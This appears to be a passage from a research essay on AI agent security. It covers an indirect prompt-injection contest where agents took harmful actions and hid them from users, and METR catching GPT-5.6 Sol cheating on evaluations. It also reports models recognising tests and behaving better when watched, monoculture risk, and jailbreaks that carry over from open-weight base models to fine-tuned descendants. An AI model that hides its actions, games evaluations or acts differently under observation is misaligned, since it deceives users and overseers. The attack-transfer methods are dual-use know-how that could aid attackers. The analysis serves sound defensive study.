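*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement of concealed failures, from the public competition that Nguyen and colleagues cite. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the contest for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes, and AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sponsored it.

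Participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the model used tools for tasks such as shopping or healthcare, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. Each scenario gave the model a harmless request from a user and gave the attacker one place to insert text, such as a product review or a comment in a file. The attacker had to make the model take a specific harmful action close to its assigned task. In one scenario, the user asked for a five-star review, and the attacker tried to make the agent post a one-star review and tell the user that it had posted the five-star one.

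A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the final answer on up to three criteria, which always included concealment. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false justification. An attack generally had to pass both checks to count, but seven scenarios used only the check on actions and two used only the check on the answer. The headline figures therefore include some attacks whose answers were not scored.

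The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, excluding duplicates. They submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2% of all attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that remained after four pilots were excluded, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. A model's score on a hard science exam predicted little about its resistance to attack, and its developer seemed to matter more.

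Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, and its answer passed in only about 24% of those, so the 0.5% figure leaves out most of its harmful actions. Participants saw each response before deciding whether to submit it, so these pass rates may overstate how often a harmful action stays hidden.

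### How well the attacks transferred

Dziemian and colleagues then tested whether attacks that beat one model also worked on others. They sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded at rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 VL rarely worked on Opus 4.5 (0%) or Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1%), but 25% to 64% of them worked on more vulnerable models.

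One participant's attack template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take these results as a sign of basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

The 44–81% range probably generalizes less than it appears to. With 44 attacks, each percentage could be off by about 15 points either way by chance. The attacks also came from the minority of scenarios in which Opus 4.5 failed, and those scenarios may have been easier to attack on every model. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may inflate the transfer rates. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Attacks also didn't always work when rerun on the model they had originally beaten.

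The competition also gave attackers more information than usual. They saw the conversation so far and knew the exact action to aim for, whereas a real supplier would have to guess how the purchasing assistant places orders. Most models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the organisers asked vendors to disable extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack. That seems right for an attacker with one try, but a supplier who can keep sending offers, or build up a deception over several messages, could do better.

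Newer models do better on attacks from these contests. Gray Swan tested Astra, with safeguards on, against 1,810 attacks from contests in early 2026. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% was for a single attempt, so the figures aren't comparable.) Anthropic, which develops Claude, says its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. However, these tests replay attacks first made on earlier models.

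### What a passed test is worth

Firms that build on a shared base model rely on tests of that model, often the developer's own. A test that misleads one firm can therefore mislead all of them. These tests predict behaviour in use only if the model gets its score without cheating and behaves the same way outside the test.

METR ran into the scoring problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR counted as cheating any run in which the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. The result depended heavily on how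 METR treated those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, with the same model and the same runs. METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.)

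Undetected cheating in a test is also a concealed failure, but it misleads the tester instead of the user. METR caught this model cheating often enough to know there was a problem. If the model had cheated less clumsily, METR might have mistaken the 270 hours for a genuine result.

Models also recognise tests. In some of Apollo's tests, run at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being tested but doesn't always put it into words, so counts based on written reasoning can miss some of it. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more than earlier models did. *Chinese AI models are learning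 to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

It is less clear how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 for giving little or no estimate of this effect. According to the card, internal signs of test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but readers can't tell whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

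A model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

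Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether coding agents respect warnings. All six models did worse in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test was for, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed it was about resisting prompt injection, presumably because they took a genuine warning for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly. If the effect is real, training a model to resist injection could make it worse at following legitimate warnings, at least in tests.

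OpenAI checked whether test recognition explained Astra's better behaviour. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor raised 53% fewer serious flags for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the gap was about 57%. Recognition stated in the reasoning therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, but the check can't rule out that Astra recognised tests without mentioning them.

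METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour mildly reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could catch such behaviour. It warned that a successor that appeared to misbehave much less might simply have learned to avoid detection. Astra misbehaves less in most tests, but OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra may be both better behaved and harder to monitor, and the published tests can't fully separate the two.

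### How much of this is new

Ordinary software can fail silently too. A backup program can report success every night while saving empty files. Malicious code can also be hidden in software. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that secretly added a back door to the login program. The compiler also added the code that did this to each new copy of itself, so the source code of both programs looked clean. Software can even detect when it is being tested, as in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which cut their pollution during emissions tests.

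So silent failure, hidden malice and test recognition all existed before language models. But Thompson's compiler and Volkswagen's engine software each contained code that someone had written to deceive, and investigators could in principle find it. Engineers can, for example, rebuild a suspect compiler with an independent one and compare the results. After a supplier's offer misleads the purchasing assistant, the assistant's program and weights are exactly what they were before. A check for altered files finds nothing, and the only evidence is in the text the model read and the actions it took. (A planted backdoor does alter the weights, but nobody can read them as they would source code.)

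Concealment has also become much easier. Thompson's trick required an expert with access to the compiler. The attackers in the competition only had to write text, and the model could produce an explanation that suited the user's request. Volkswagen's engineers had to write a test detector for their cars, but no engineer had to write one for Fable 5.2. According to Infobae, OpenAI says its models get better at spotting tests with each generation.

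A purchasing firm can deal with these failures without deciding whether models have intentions. It needs to know which orders went out, whether the buyer could have noticed a problem, and which independent record would have revealed it. An order log that the model can't edit helps with all three, whatever caused the bad order. Shkolnikov makes a similar point about old poker-playing computers, which cost gamblers money even though nobody thought the machines intended to deceive them.

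A model's intentions matter more to a developer that wants to retrain it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* argues that better training signals and calibration can reduce misleading output that has no goal behind it, whereas strategic deception calls for limits on a model's objectives and on its awareness of its situation. A model with its own goal might also learn to get round a firm's checks, but so might a human attacker who wants to keep a bad order hidden. In either case, the firm has to put its checks out of the model's reach.

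## What makes failures correlated, and why it matters to an attacker

A purchasing firm with a reliable order log can count the bad orders it placed, but it can't tell from the log alone whether the same supplier's offer fooled two other firms that month or two hundred. That number depends partly on how vulnerable each firm's assistant is and partly on whether the same texts work on all of them.

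*Correlated failure* means that several systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. It is easy to confuse with high average vulnerability. If two weak assistants each fall to 90% of attacks and their failures are independent, 81% of attacks will beat both (0.9 × 0.9). They fail together often, but their failures are not correlated. If two strong assistants each fall to 5% of attacks, only 0.25% of attacks would beat both if their failures were independent. If the same 5% beat both, joint failures are 20 times as common. A company that bought the second assistant to check the first would gain no protection from it, even though each does well in its own tests.

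### How correlation changes the damage

Suppose attackers try many different attacks on $N$ products. An attack compromises each product with probability $p$, and $r$ is the correlation between the outcomes for any two products: 0 if the outcomes are independent, and 1 if the two always fall or hold together. The average number of compromised products is $Np$, whatever the value of $r$. The variance is another matter. Each product contributes $p(1-p)$, and each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs adds a covariance of $rp(1-p)$. For the number compromised, $K$, this gives

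$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)r]$$

With 200 products and $p = 0.05$, an attack compromises 10 products on average. If $r = 0$, the variance is 9.5 and the standard deviation is about 3, so almost every attack compromises between 1 and 20 products. If $r = 0.3$, the bracket equals 60.7 and the standard deviation rises to about 24. Even a weak correlation of $r = 0.05$ raises the standard deviation to about 10, because the formula multiplies $r$ by $N-1$.

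A simple model can illustrate a standard deviation of 24 around an average of 10. In each attack, every product has a 55% chance of taking a shared outcome, which is a compromise in one attack in 20. Otherwise, it has its own independent 5% chance of being compromised. This gives the same average and a correlation of 0.3. Nineteen attacks in 20 then compromise four or five products each on average, while the other compromises about 114. Other models with the same average and correlation would give different numbers, but in all of them the damage varies far more from one attack to the next than it would if products failed independently.

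A single firm would not notice whether failures are correlated, since its own risk is 5% either way, but an insurer would, because insurers rely on large numbers of clients to make losses predictable. If failures are independent, going from 200 clients to 20,000 cuts the standard deviation of the share compromised from about 1.5 percentage points to 0.15. With a correlation of $r = 0.3$, the standard deviation stays at about 12 points however many clients the insurer signs.

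Shared weights are only one possible cause of correlation. Products may also use the same training data, guard model or published prompt template. Attack quality produces some correlation even among unrelated models, because a well-written attack will beat more assistants of every kind than a clumsy one. Even if 80% of the attacks that beat one model also beat a second, the failures may not be correlated, because the second model may be vulnerable to most attacks. To attribute correlation to the base model, researchers have to run the same attacks on products that share a base model and on products that don't.

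Sharing a base model does not make $r$ equal to 1 either, because the harness also matters, as the INFUSE replays showed. Copies of one model can also fail together without an outside attacker. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model. The agents also coordinated over a message board, so shared weights may not be the only reason they failed together.

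### The attacker's sum

An attacker pays once to find an attack that works, and then pays a little more for each target. Call the search cost $F$, the cost per target $c$, the success rate $s$, the value of a success $v$ and the number of targets $n$. The attack pays when

$$n(sv - c) > F$$

Suppose the search costs $50,000, each target costs $10 to reach, one attempt in five succeeds, and a success brings in $500. Each target is then worth $90 on average (0.2 × $500, less $10), and the attacker makes a profit from 556 targets upwards. The figures are invented, but they show how sharply the answer depends on the success rate:

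| Success rate | Average gain per target, after costs | Targets needed for a profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $90 | 556 |
| 10% | $40 | 1,251 |
| 5% | $15 | 3,334 |
| 2% | $0 | No number is enough |

A defence that still lets one attack in 50 through would end this particular business.

With only one target, the same attack would need a prize of just over $250,000. A shared base model can supply the other 555 targets, so the attacker may not have to start again for each one. A small firm therefore can't safely rule out an attack just because nobody would probably spend $50,000 to rob it alone. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel et al., 2022) noted that hundreds of deployed applications already ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.

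Correlation affects the inequality only through $s$, because attackers try several attacks and keep the best. Suppose the $50,000 pays for trying 20 attacks on the 200 products described above. If failures are independent, all 20 attacks do about equally well. The best might compromise 16 products, a success rate of 8%, and the whole campaign earns about $6,000 before the search cost. If the correlation is 0.3, as in the simple model, one attack in 20 compromises about 114 products, a success rate of 57%, and the campaign earns about $55,000 before the search cost. The average product is equally vulnerable in both cases, but the campaign is worth running only when failures are correlated.

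The attacker also learns more from each test when failures are correlated. An attack that works on the first five products will probably work on many of the rest, so the attacker doesn't need to test it on all 200.

The inequality leaves out time. If the provider notices the attack and blocks it after 300 targets, the attacker in the first example has earned $27,000, for a net loss of $23,000. Concealed failures therefore help the attacker even if they don't change the success rate, because they make the campaign more likely to reach its 556th target.

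### The monoculture argument

A *monoculture* is a population of systems so alike that one weakness affects many of them. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, the security specialist Dan Geer thinks Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word for computers, at a workshop in 1997. Geer himself did much to popularise it. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. A worm such as Slammer could spread quickly because the next computer it reached would probably be running Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

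They argued mainly that a spare machine protects against random faults, because two machines seldom break at the same moment, but does little against a worm if both have the same flaw. They concluded that only variety helps, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry. They wrote that this "would moot monoculture risk". The variance formula suggests a more modest benefit. If the 200 products split into two equal groups that fail independently of each other, with $r = 0.3$ inside each group, the standard deviation falls from 24 to about 17.

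A trade association that had long campaigned against Microsoft published the report, though it said that the seven co-authors had reached their conclusions independently. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer lost his job at a consulting company after the report came out. In March 2006, Microsoft announced that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to make the system more resilient to worms, which Geer took as total vindication.

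Unlike most attacks on language models, a worm spreads from the computers it infects, so $c$ is close to zero and the worm is worth releasing at almost any success rate. The supplier in the three-assistant example has to get an offer in front of each assistant. That makes a shared base model less dangerous than Windows was in 2003, at least while the products don't exchange messages. Agents that do could lower $c$ again, since one misled agent can pass the text on to others, as Ash did.

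Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, extended the argument from software flaws to decisions. They used "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They showed that, even without an attacker or a bug, this can leave the decision-makers worse off when their choices affect each other, as when firms compete to hire the same people.

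Bommasani and colleagues worried about the people these systems affect, such as a job applicant whom every employer rejects because all of them use similar screening software. They also widened the definition of monoculture to include systems that are merely built alike, which fits products on a shared base model better than Kleinberg and Raghavan's definition does.

### Shared data and shared models

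To measure the problem, Bommasani and colleagues divided the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate that independence would predict:

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{\Pr(\text{system 1 fails}) \times \dots \times \Pr(\text{system } k \text{ fails})}$$

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of applicants. If their errors are independent, 0.8% of applicants will be wrongly rejected by all three. If the true figure is 8%, $H$ is 10, the ratio of the true rate to the rate expected under independence. An $H$ of 1 means that joint rejections are no more common than they would be if the errors were independent. The measure separates correlation from average error, and it works equally well with attacks in place of applicants.

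$H$ depends on the failure rate as well as the correlation. For two systems with the same failure rate $p$ and a correlation $r$ between their failures, $H = 1 + r(1-p)/p$. A correlation of 0.3 therefore gives $H = 6.7$ when each system fails 5% of the time, but only 1.3 when each fails half the time. Bommasani and colleagues found little relation between $H$ and accuracy in their experiments, but anyone comparing a robust group of models with a fragile one should report the failure rates alongside $H$.

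The experiments tested shared data and shared models separately. The shared-data experiments trained small models on different tasks, such as predicting from census records whether a person has a job or health insurance. In one arm, every model in a group learned from the same people's records, while in the other, each learned from different people drawn from the same source. Error rates were almost identical in the two arms, but the models with shared data generally failed the same people more often. There were exceptions, and the gap in shared failures closed as the datasets grew.

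The excess was clearer for individuals than for racial groups, where $H$ stayed near 1. Similarly, in security testing, a table of success rates by type of attack could look unremarkable even if the same few attacks succeeded against every model.

The results for shared models were mixed. In one experiment, models had to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some were built on CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, and others were trained only on the photographs. Bommasani and colleagues expected the models built on CLIP to fail together more, but found the opposite. They suspect that the models trained from scratch all picked up the quirks of the same photo collection, which would mean that shared data caused their failures to correlate.

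In experiments with the language model RoBERTa, failures overlapped most when adaptation left all the original weights unchanged, as expected. But a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged produced about as much overlap as full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The number of shared weights is therefore a poor predictor of shared failures, and a firm that retrained every weight can't assume that its product is free of the base model's failures.

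These were small models making mistakes on ordinary inputs. Attackers look for inputs that no ordinary test set contains, so only experiments with attacks can show how often models derived from a base model inherit its weaknesses.

### The case for sharing

Much of the case against monoculture relies on an analogy with farming. Geer (2003), in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, pointed out that the richest ecosystems are the most diverse, while monocultures need ever more energy and fertiliser. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a quick analogy with farming shouldn't convince anyone. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They consider decisions such as hiring and lending, and doubt that monoculture makes a person more likely to be rejected everywhere. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare that a hiring market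 can lose to monoculture, and finds no grave risk in markets that fit its model.

Neither defence deals with an attacker. A job applicant normally has one career history, while an attacker can write 20 versions of an offer and send the one that works on everybody.

A better argument for sharing is that it can make each product more secure. A large provider can afford more testing than 200 small firms, outside researchers look harder at a model that millions of people use, and one repair can protect every customer, as when Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers. In the formula, sharing raises $r$ but may lower $p$. Suppose this attention cuts the chance of compromise from 5% to 1%. With 200 products and $r = 0.3$, the average number compromised falls from 10 to 2, and the standard deviation is about 11. The average is a fifth of that in the independent population, but the standard deviation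 is still more than three times as large. An individual firm should probably accept this trade-off, but a regulator who worries about many hospitals failing in the same week might not.

The argument for sharing a model also depends on repairs reaching everyone who uses it. Geer and colleagues pointed out that the patch was six months old when Slammer struck. Many home users didn't know how to install patches, and operators of critical systems feared that a patch would break something. A provider can change a hosted model for all its customers at once, but a downloaded open-weight model stays as it was until its user replaces it, much like an unpatched Windows computer. The argument for sharing is therefore considerably stronger for hosted models than for open-weight ones. Popularity also attracts both attackers and helpful researchers, so it could raise the number of known attacks before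 it lowers $p$.

### How concentrated base models are

Nobody has a complete list of which products run on which models. Even for open models, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found few sources on actual use, and fewer that are systematically reliable. Researchers mostly count what they can see on Hugging Face.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and the new models that other people built from them. Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 1% of these new models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Over the same period, the share built from Meta's Llama models rose to a peak of 44% and then fell to 11%.

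The *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, economists' usual measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared shares. Here it is the chance that two descendants picked at random belong to the same family. With shares of 69% and 11%, it is about 0.49. If failures within a family had a correlation of 0.3, and different families failed independently, the average correlation across all pairs would be about 0.15. For 200 products with $p = 0.05$, the number of failures would then have a standard deviation of about 17.

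That calculation probably overstates the danger, because Qwen is a family of models and an attack on one may not work on another. Its third generation alone has 66 models, ranging from under a billion weights to hundreds of billions. The 69% also covers only one month, when Alibaba released a new generation. Lambert and Brand relied on tags that name each model's parent, and counted only descendants with more than five downloads. They counted each of these equally, so a model with six downloads has the same weight as one that a bank runs.

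Hosted use looks different. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, DeepSeek's models processed 31.1% of the counted text in January 2026 and Xiaomi's processed 27.2%. Meta's share had fallen from 37.4% to zero in a year. But Lambert and Brand had data only for the ten most-used open models each month, so Meta's models may still have been in use but ranked eleventh or lower. The figures also leave out closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, which many products depend on. Still, both counts indicate that developers switch quickly. An attacker who spent $50,000 on an attack against Llama in early 2025 would have had fewer new targets a year later, though older products may not have switched.

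Family trees give some idea of how far a single model can spread. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models of all kinds on Hugging Face. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants over up to five generations, and some other trees were considerably larger. They also compared the models' descriptions, such as licences and languages, and found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. They did not compare the models' behaviour, which limits the finding's relevance to security. The trees are also incomplete because they depend on the same kind of tags. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used trained annotators to record ancestry because Hugging Face's data often omits it.

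In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business relationships, including those involving closed models, from more than 13,000 public documents. Among 1,204 companies with ties that involve AI models, the top tenth held about 85% of the ties. The concentration index was 0.036, the same as for 28 companies with equal shares.

These ties include partnerships and investments as well as supply, and a press release counts as much as a contract for billions of requests. The search also started from 36 large model providers, which makes those companies look more central. But Cen and colleagues think that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration. They report that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. The top tenth's share rose, but so did the equivalent number of equal companies, which suggests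 that concentration is falling.

Their data also shows indirect dependence. For example, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. A client that chose IBM to avoid depending on OpenAI might depend on OpenAI anyway.

Sometimes customers can't know which base model a product uses because the supplier hasn't disclosed it. In March 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor launched Composer 2 without saying that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Kimi employees discovered this by examining the model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi. Cursor then confirmed it and said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind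 the final product. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5. The next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Before the disclosure, a company could have bought Composer 2 for its programmers and an email agent built on Kimi K2.5 (like four of the agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues), and listed their suppliers as unrelated in its threat model. It wouldn't have known to ask whether the same attacks would work on both, which is uncertain after so much extra training.

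Outsiders can sometimes infer a model's ancestry from its answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often models give each possible one-token reply, and assigns each model to the family of its nearest neighbour. Among 163 models, this method identified the documented family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. That accuracy could help an attacker choose which open-weight model to practise on, but a customer who used the method to find out what a supplier has built on would be wrong about two times in five.

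## Attacks that carry over from a base model to its descendants

An attacker who knows which open-weight model a product descends from can download that model and practise attacks on it in private. This helps only if the base model's weaknesses remain after the product owner's further training. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for jailbreaks.

### Practising on the base model

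In one threat model, a distributor releases a chat model with open weights, and a firm fine-tunes it on private data for a product. The attacker has the released model and knows that the firm started from it, but knows nothing about the firm's data or training settings and can't query the product. In NIST's terms, the attacker has model control over the base model but no query access to the product. The attacker can still fine-tune copies of the base model on other data and use them as stand-ins for the product.

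The ban on queries makes the test stricter than many real attacks, since the dishonest supplier could simply subscribe to the contract assistant. When Tan and colleagues allowed queries to five descendants of Meta's Llama 2 7B, the success rate of their best attack rose from 66–78% to 75–85%. The assumption that the attacker knows the base is more generous. Some companies advertise it, though, and Tan and colleagues cite methods that identify a model's source from its answers with over 90% accuracy. (*One Token Is Enough* did much worse, on a different test and with one-token replies.)

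They measure inheritance with the *transfer success rate* (TSR), the share of all attack prompts that succeed on both the source model, where the attacker made them, and the target:

$$\mathrm{TSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,T_i$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if prompt $i$ jailbreaks the source and 0 if it doesn't, and $T_i$ is the same for the target. Suppose an attacker makes 100 prompts on a base model. Fifty of them jailbreak the base, and 30 of those also jailbreak the product. Another five jailbreak only the product. The TSR is 30%, the ordinary attack success rate on the product is 35%, and 60% of the prompts that jailbreak the base still work after fine-tuning.

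The TSR cannot exceed the success rate on the source, so prompts made on a model that resists attacks will have a low TSR on every target. A high TSR also means little without a comparison with prompts made on unrelated models.

### Eight base models and their descendants

Tan and colleagues took eight chat models from 2023 and 2024 that already refused harmful requests. They fine-tuned each one separately on five public datasets (two of general instructions, two of programming and one of mathematics), which gave them 40 descendants. The training was light, with one pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples, and took about 45 minutes on eight GPUs for a typical model. Without an attack, the descendants still refused nearly all harmful requests, so the fine-tuning hadn't wiped out their safety training.

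The researchers then made jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests on each base model, using GCG, an established automated search that usually produces gibberish. Prompts made on a descendant's own base transferred clearly better than prompts made on unrelated models. The table gives average TSRs for the five descendants of each base. The prompts in the third column were made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, so they come from the same family as the targets only in the first row.

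| Base of the five targets | GCG, made on that base | GCG, made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna | Guided attack, made on that base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 40.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 0.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 1.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 19.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 9.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 2.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 9.8% | 67.2% |
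| Baichuan2 7B | 39.6% | 21.8% | 85.6% |

Below the first row, GCG prompts made on the targets' own base model had an average success rate of 21.5%, compared with 9.2% for prompts borrowed from Llama 2 and Vicuna. DeepSeek's descendants were an exception, as the borrowed prompts worked slightly more often on them. Where ancestry matched, the search using both Llama 2 and Vicuna was more successful (40.2% against 24.4%), which makes its poor results elsewhere stronger evidence that ancestry matters.

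The last column shows an attack that Tan and colleagues designed to survive fine-tuning. It favours prompts that affect the base model's internals in the same way as prompts already known to work on the attacker's own fine-tuned copies. Dividing each TSR by the same method's success rate on the base model gives a rough estimate of the share of working prompts that survive fine-tuning. This share was 36–56% for GCG, depending on the base model, and 67–89% for Tan and colleagues' attack.

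The guided attack also depended less on ancestry. It usually worked best when prepared on the target's own base model, but for many unrelated pairs of source and target it still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Prompts made on Alibaba's Qwen 7B even worked better on a descendant of DeepSeek's model than on one of Qwen's own descendants. Keeping a base model secret therefore probably protects a firm less against a skilled attacker than the GCG results suggest.

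The counts somewhat overstate the harm because a language model judged which attacks had succeeded. When two people checked 50 of the guided attack's successes against one Llama 2 descendant, they found specific, usable harmful content in 37. The other 13 responses complied with the request but were too vague or incomplete to use.

### Why a weakness might survive

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Tan and colleagues suggest that safety training works through a limited set of directions in these hidden states. Fine-tuning on harmless data leaves most of these directions in place, so a prompt that evades them in the base model will often evade them in a descendant too.

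They tested the idea with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. They ran each attack prompt through the base model, recorded the hidden states, and labelled the prompt by whether it had worked on both the base and a fine-tuned copy. After training on labels from several copies, the probe predicted which prompts would work on a copy it had no labels for. For Llama 2 7B, its accuracy was around 75% or better from about the 15th layer onwards, compared with 50% for guessing on balanced data. It did about as well when only the unseen copy had been trained on mathematics.

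An attacker can therefore estimate which prompts will survive fine-tuning before the firm begins it, but the probe's accuracy doesn't establish why they survive. The probe may only be detecting how decisively a prompt beats the base model, since an attack that barely works is the most likely to fail after any small change. The labels also count prompts that failed on the base model as not transferring, so if the data included any, some of the accuracy came from recognising attacks that had never worked. Lightly trained copies of one model behave similarly, which makes any of them easier to predict from the others.

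Tan and colleagues' comparison of classifiers shows that accuracy in predicting transfer is weak evidence that a classifier has found what causes transfer. Two more flexible classifiers were more accurate than the linear probe (80.5% and 82.7%, against 77.4%), but attacks guided by them succeeded only 2–3% of the time, compared with 69% for the probe. If accuracy meant that a classifier had found the cause, attacks guided by the more accurate classifiers should have succeeded more often.

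The guided attack is better evidence for the mechanism, because it pushes prompts in the direction that the probe found, and those prompts transfer more often. But it also optimises them to succeed against the base model, which they did 87% of the time on Llama 2 7B, compared with 45% for GCG. Raising the weight on transfer from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the TSR from 56% to 66% on one descendant, with 100 prompts. So the transfer signal probably helps, but much of the gain seems to come from attacking the base model more effectively.

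### Merged models

Zhe, Tan and colleagues extended the experiment to merged models in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (August 2026), using six of the same base models and the same five datasets. For each base, they merged two of the five descendants to make the target and gave the attacker the other three to merge and practise on. They repeated this for all ten possible splits. The attacker looked for a piece of added text that would work even on the most resistant mixture of the three.

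The attack's success rate ranged from 61.3% against merged descendants of Llama 2 13B to 89.1% against those of DeepSeek. Without an attack, the merged models refused nearly everything. The results for Llama 2 7B stayed between 58% and 68% across six merging methods, and the added text was much less effective on merged models from a different base. Zhe and colleagues also call their measure a transfer success rate, but they count every success on the target, whether or not the prompt worked on the source, so their figures can be higher than those in *One Leak Away* for the same attack.

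The paper's two explanations for the weakness are in tension. Its main argument traces the weakness to the shared base model, but it also concludes that the weakness arises mainly from merging, because the same attack succeeded only 27–51% of the time on ordinary fine-tuned models.

The new attack probably did better on merged models because the attacker had practised on merged models. Merging alone doesn't seem to have made the models much more vulnerable. Plain GCG prompts made on the base succeeded 18.1% of the time on merged models, averaged over the six bases, and 17.6% of the time on the ordinary descendants in *One Leak Away*. The two papers share two authors as well as models and datasets, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

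### When fine-tuning breaks the attack

The best counter-evidence comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered an image until it jailbroke Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2-VL. They then fine-tuned the model on 3,927 safety examples, updating different parts of it each time, and tried the image again. The table gives the results for the version with seven billion weights. The ranges in the second column cover four limits on how far the image could change.

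| Part that fine-tuning changed | Image made for the base | Attack that allows for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
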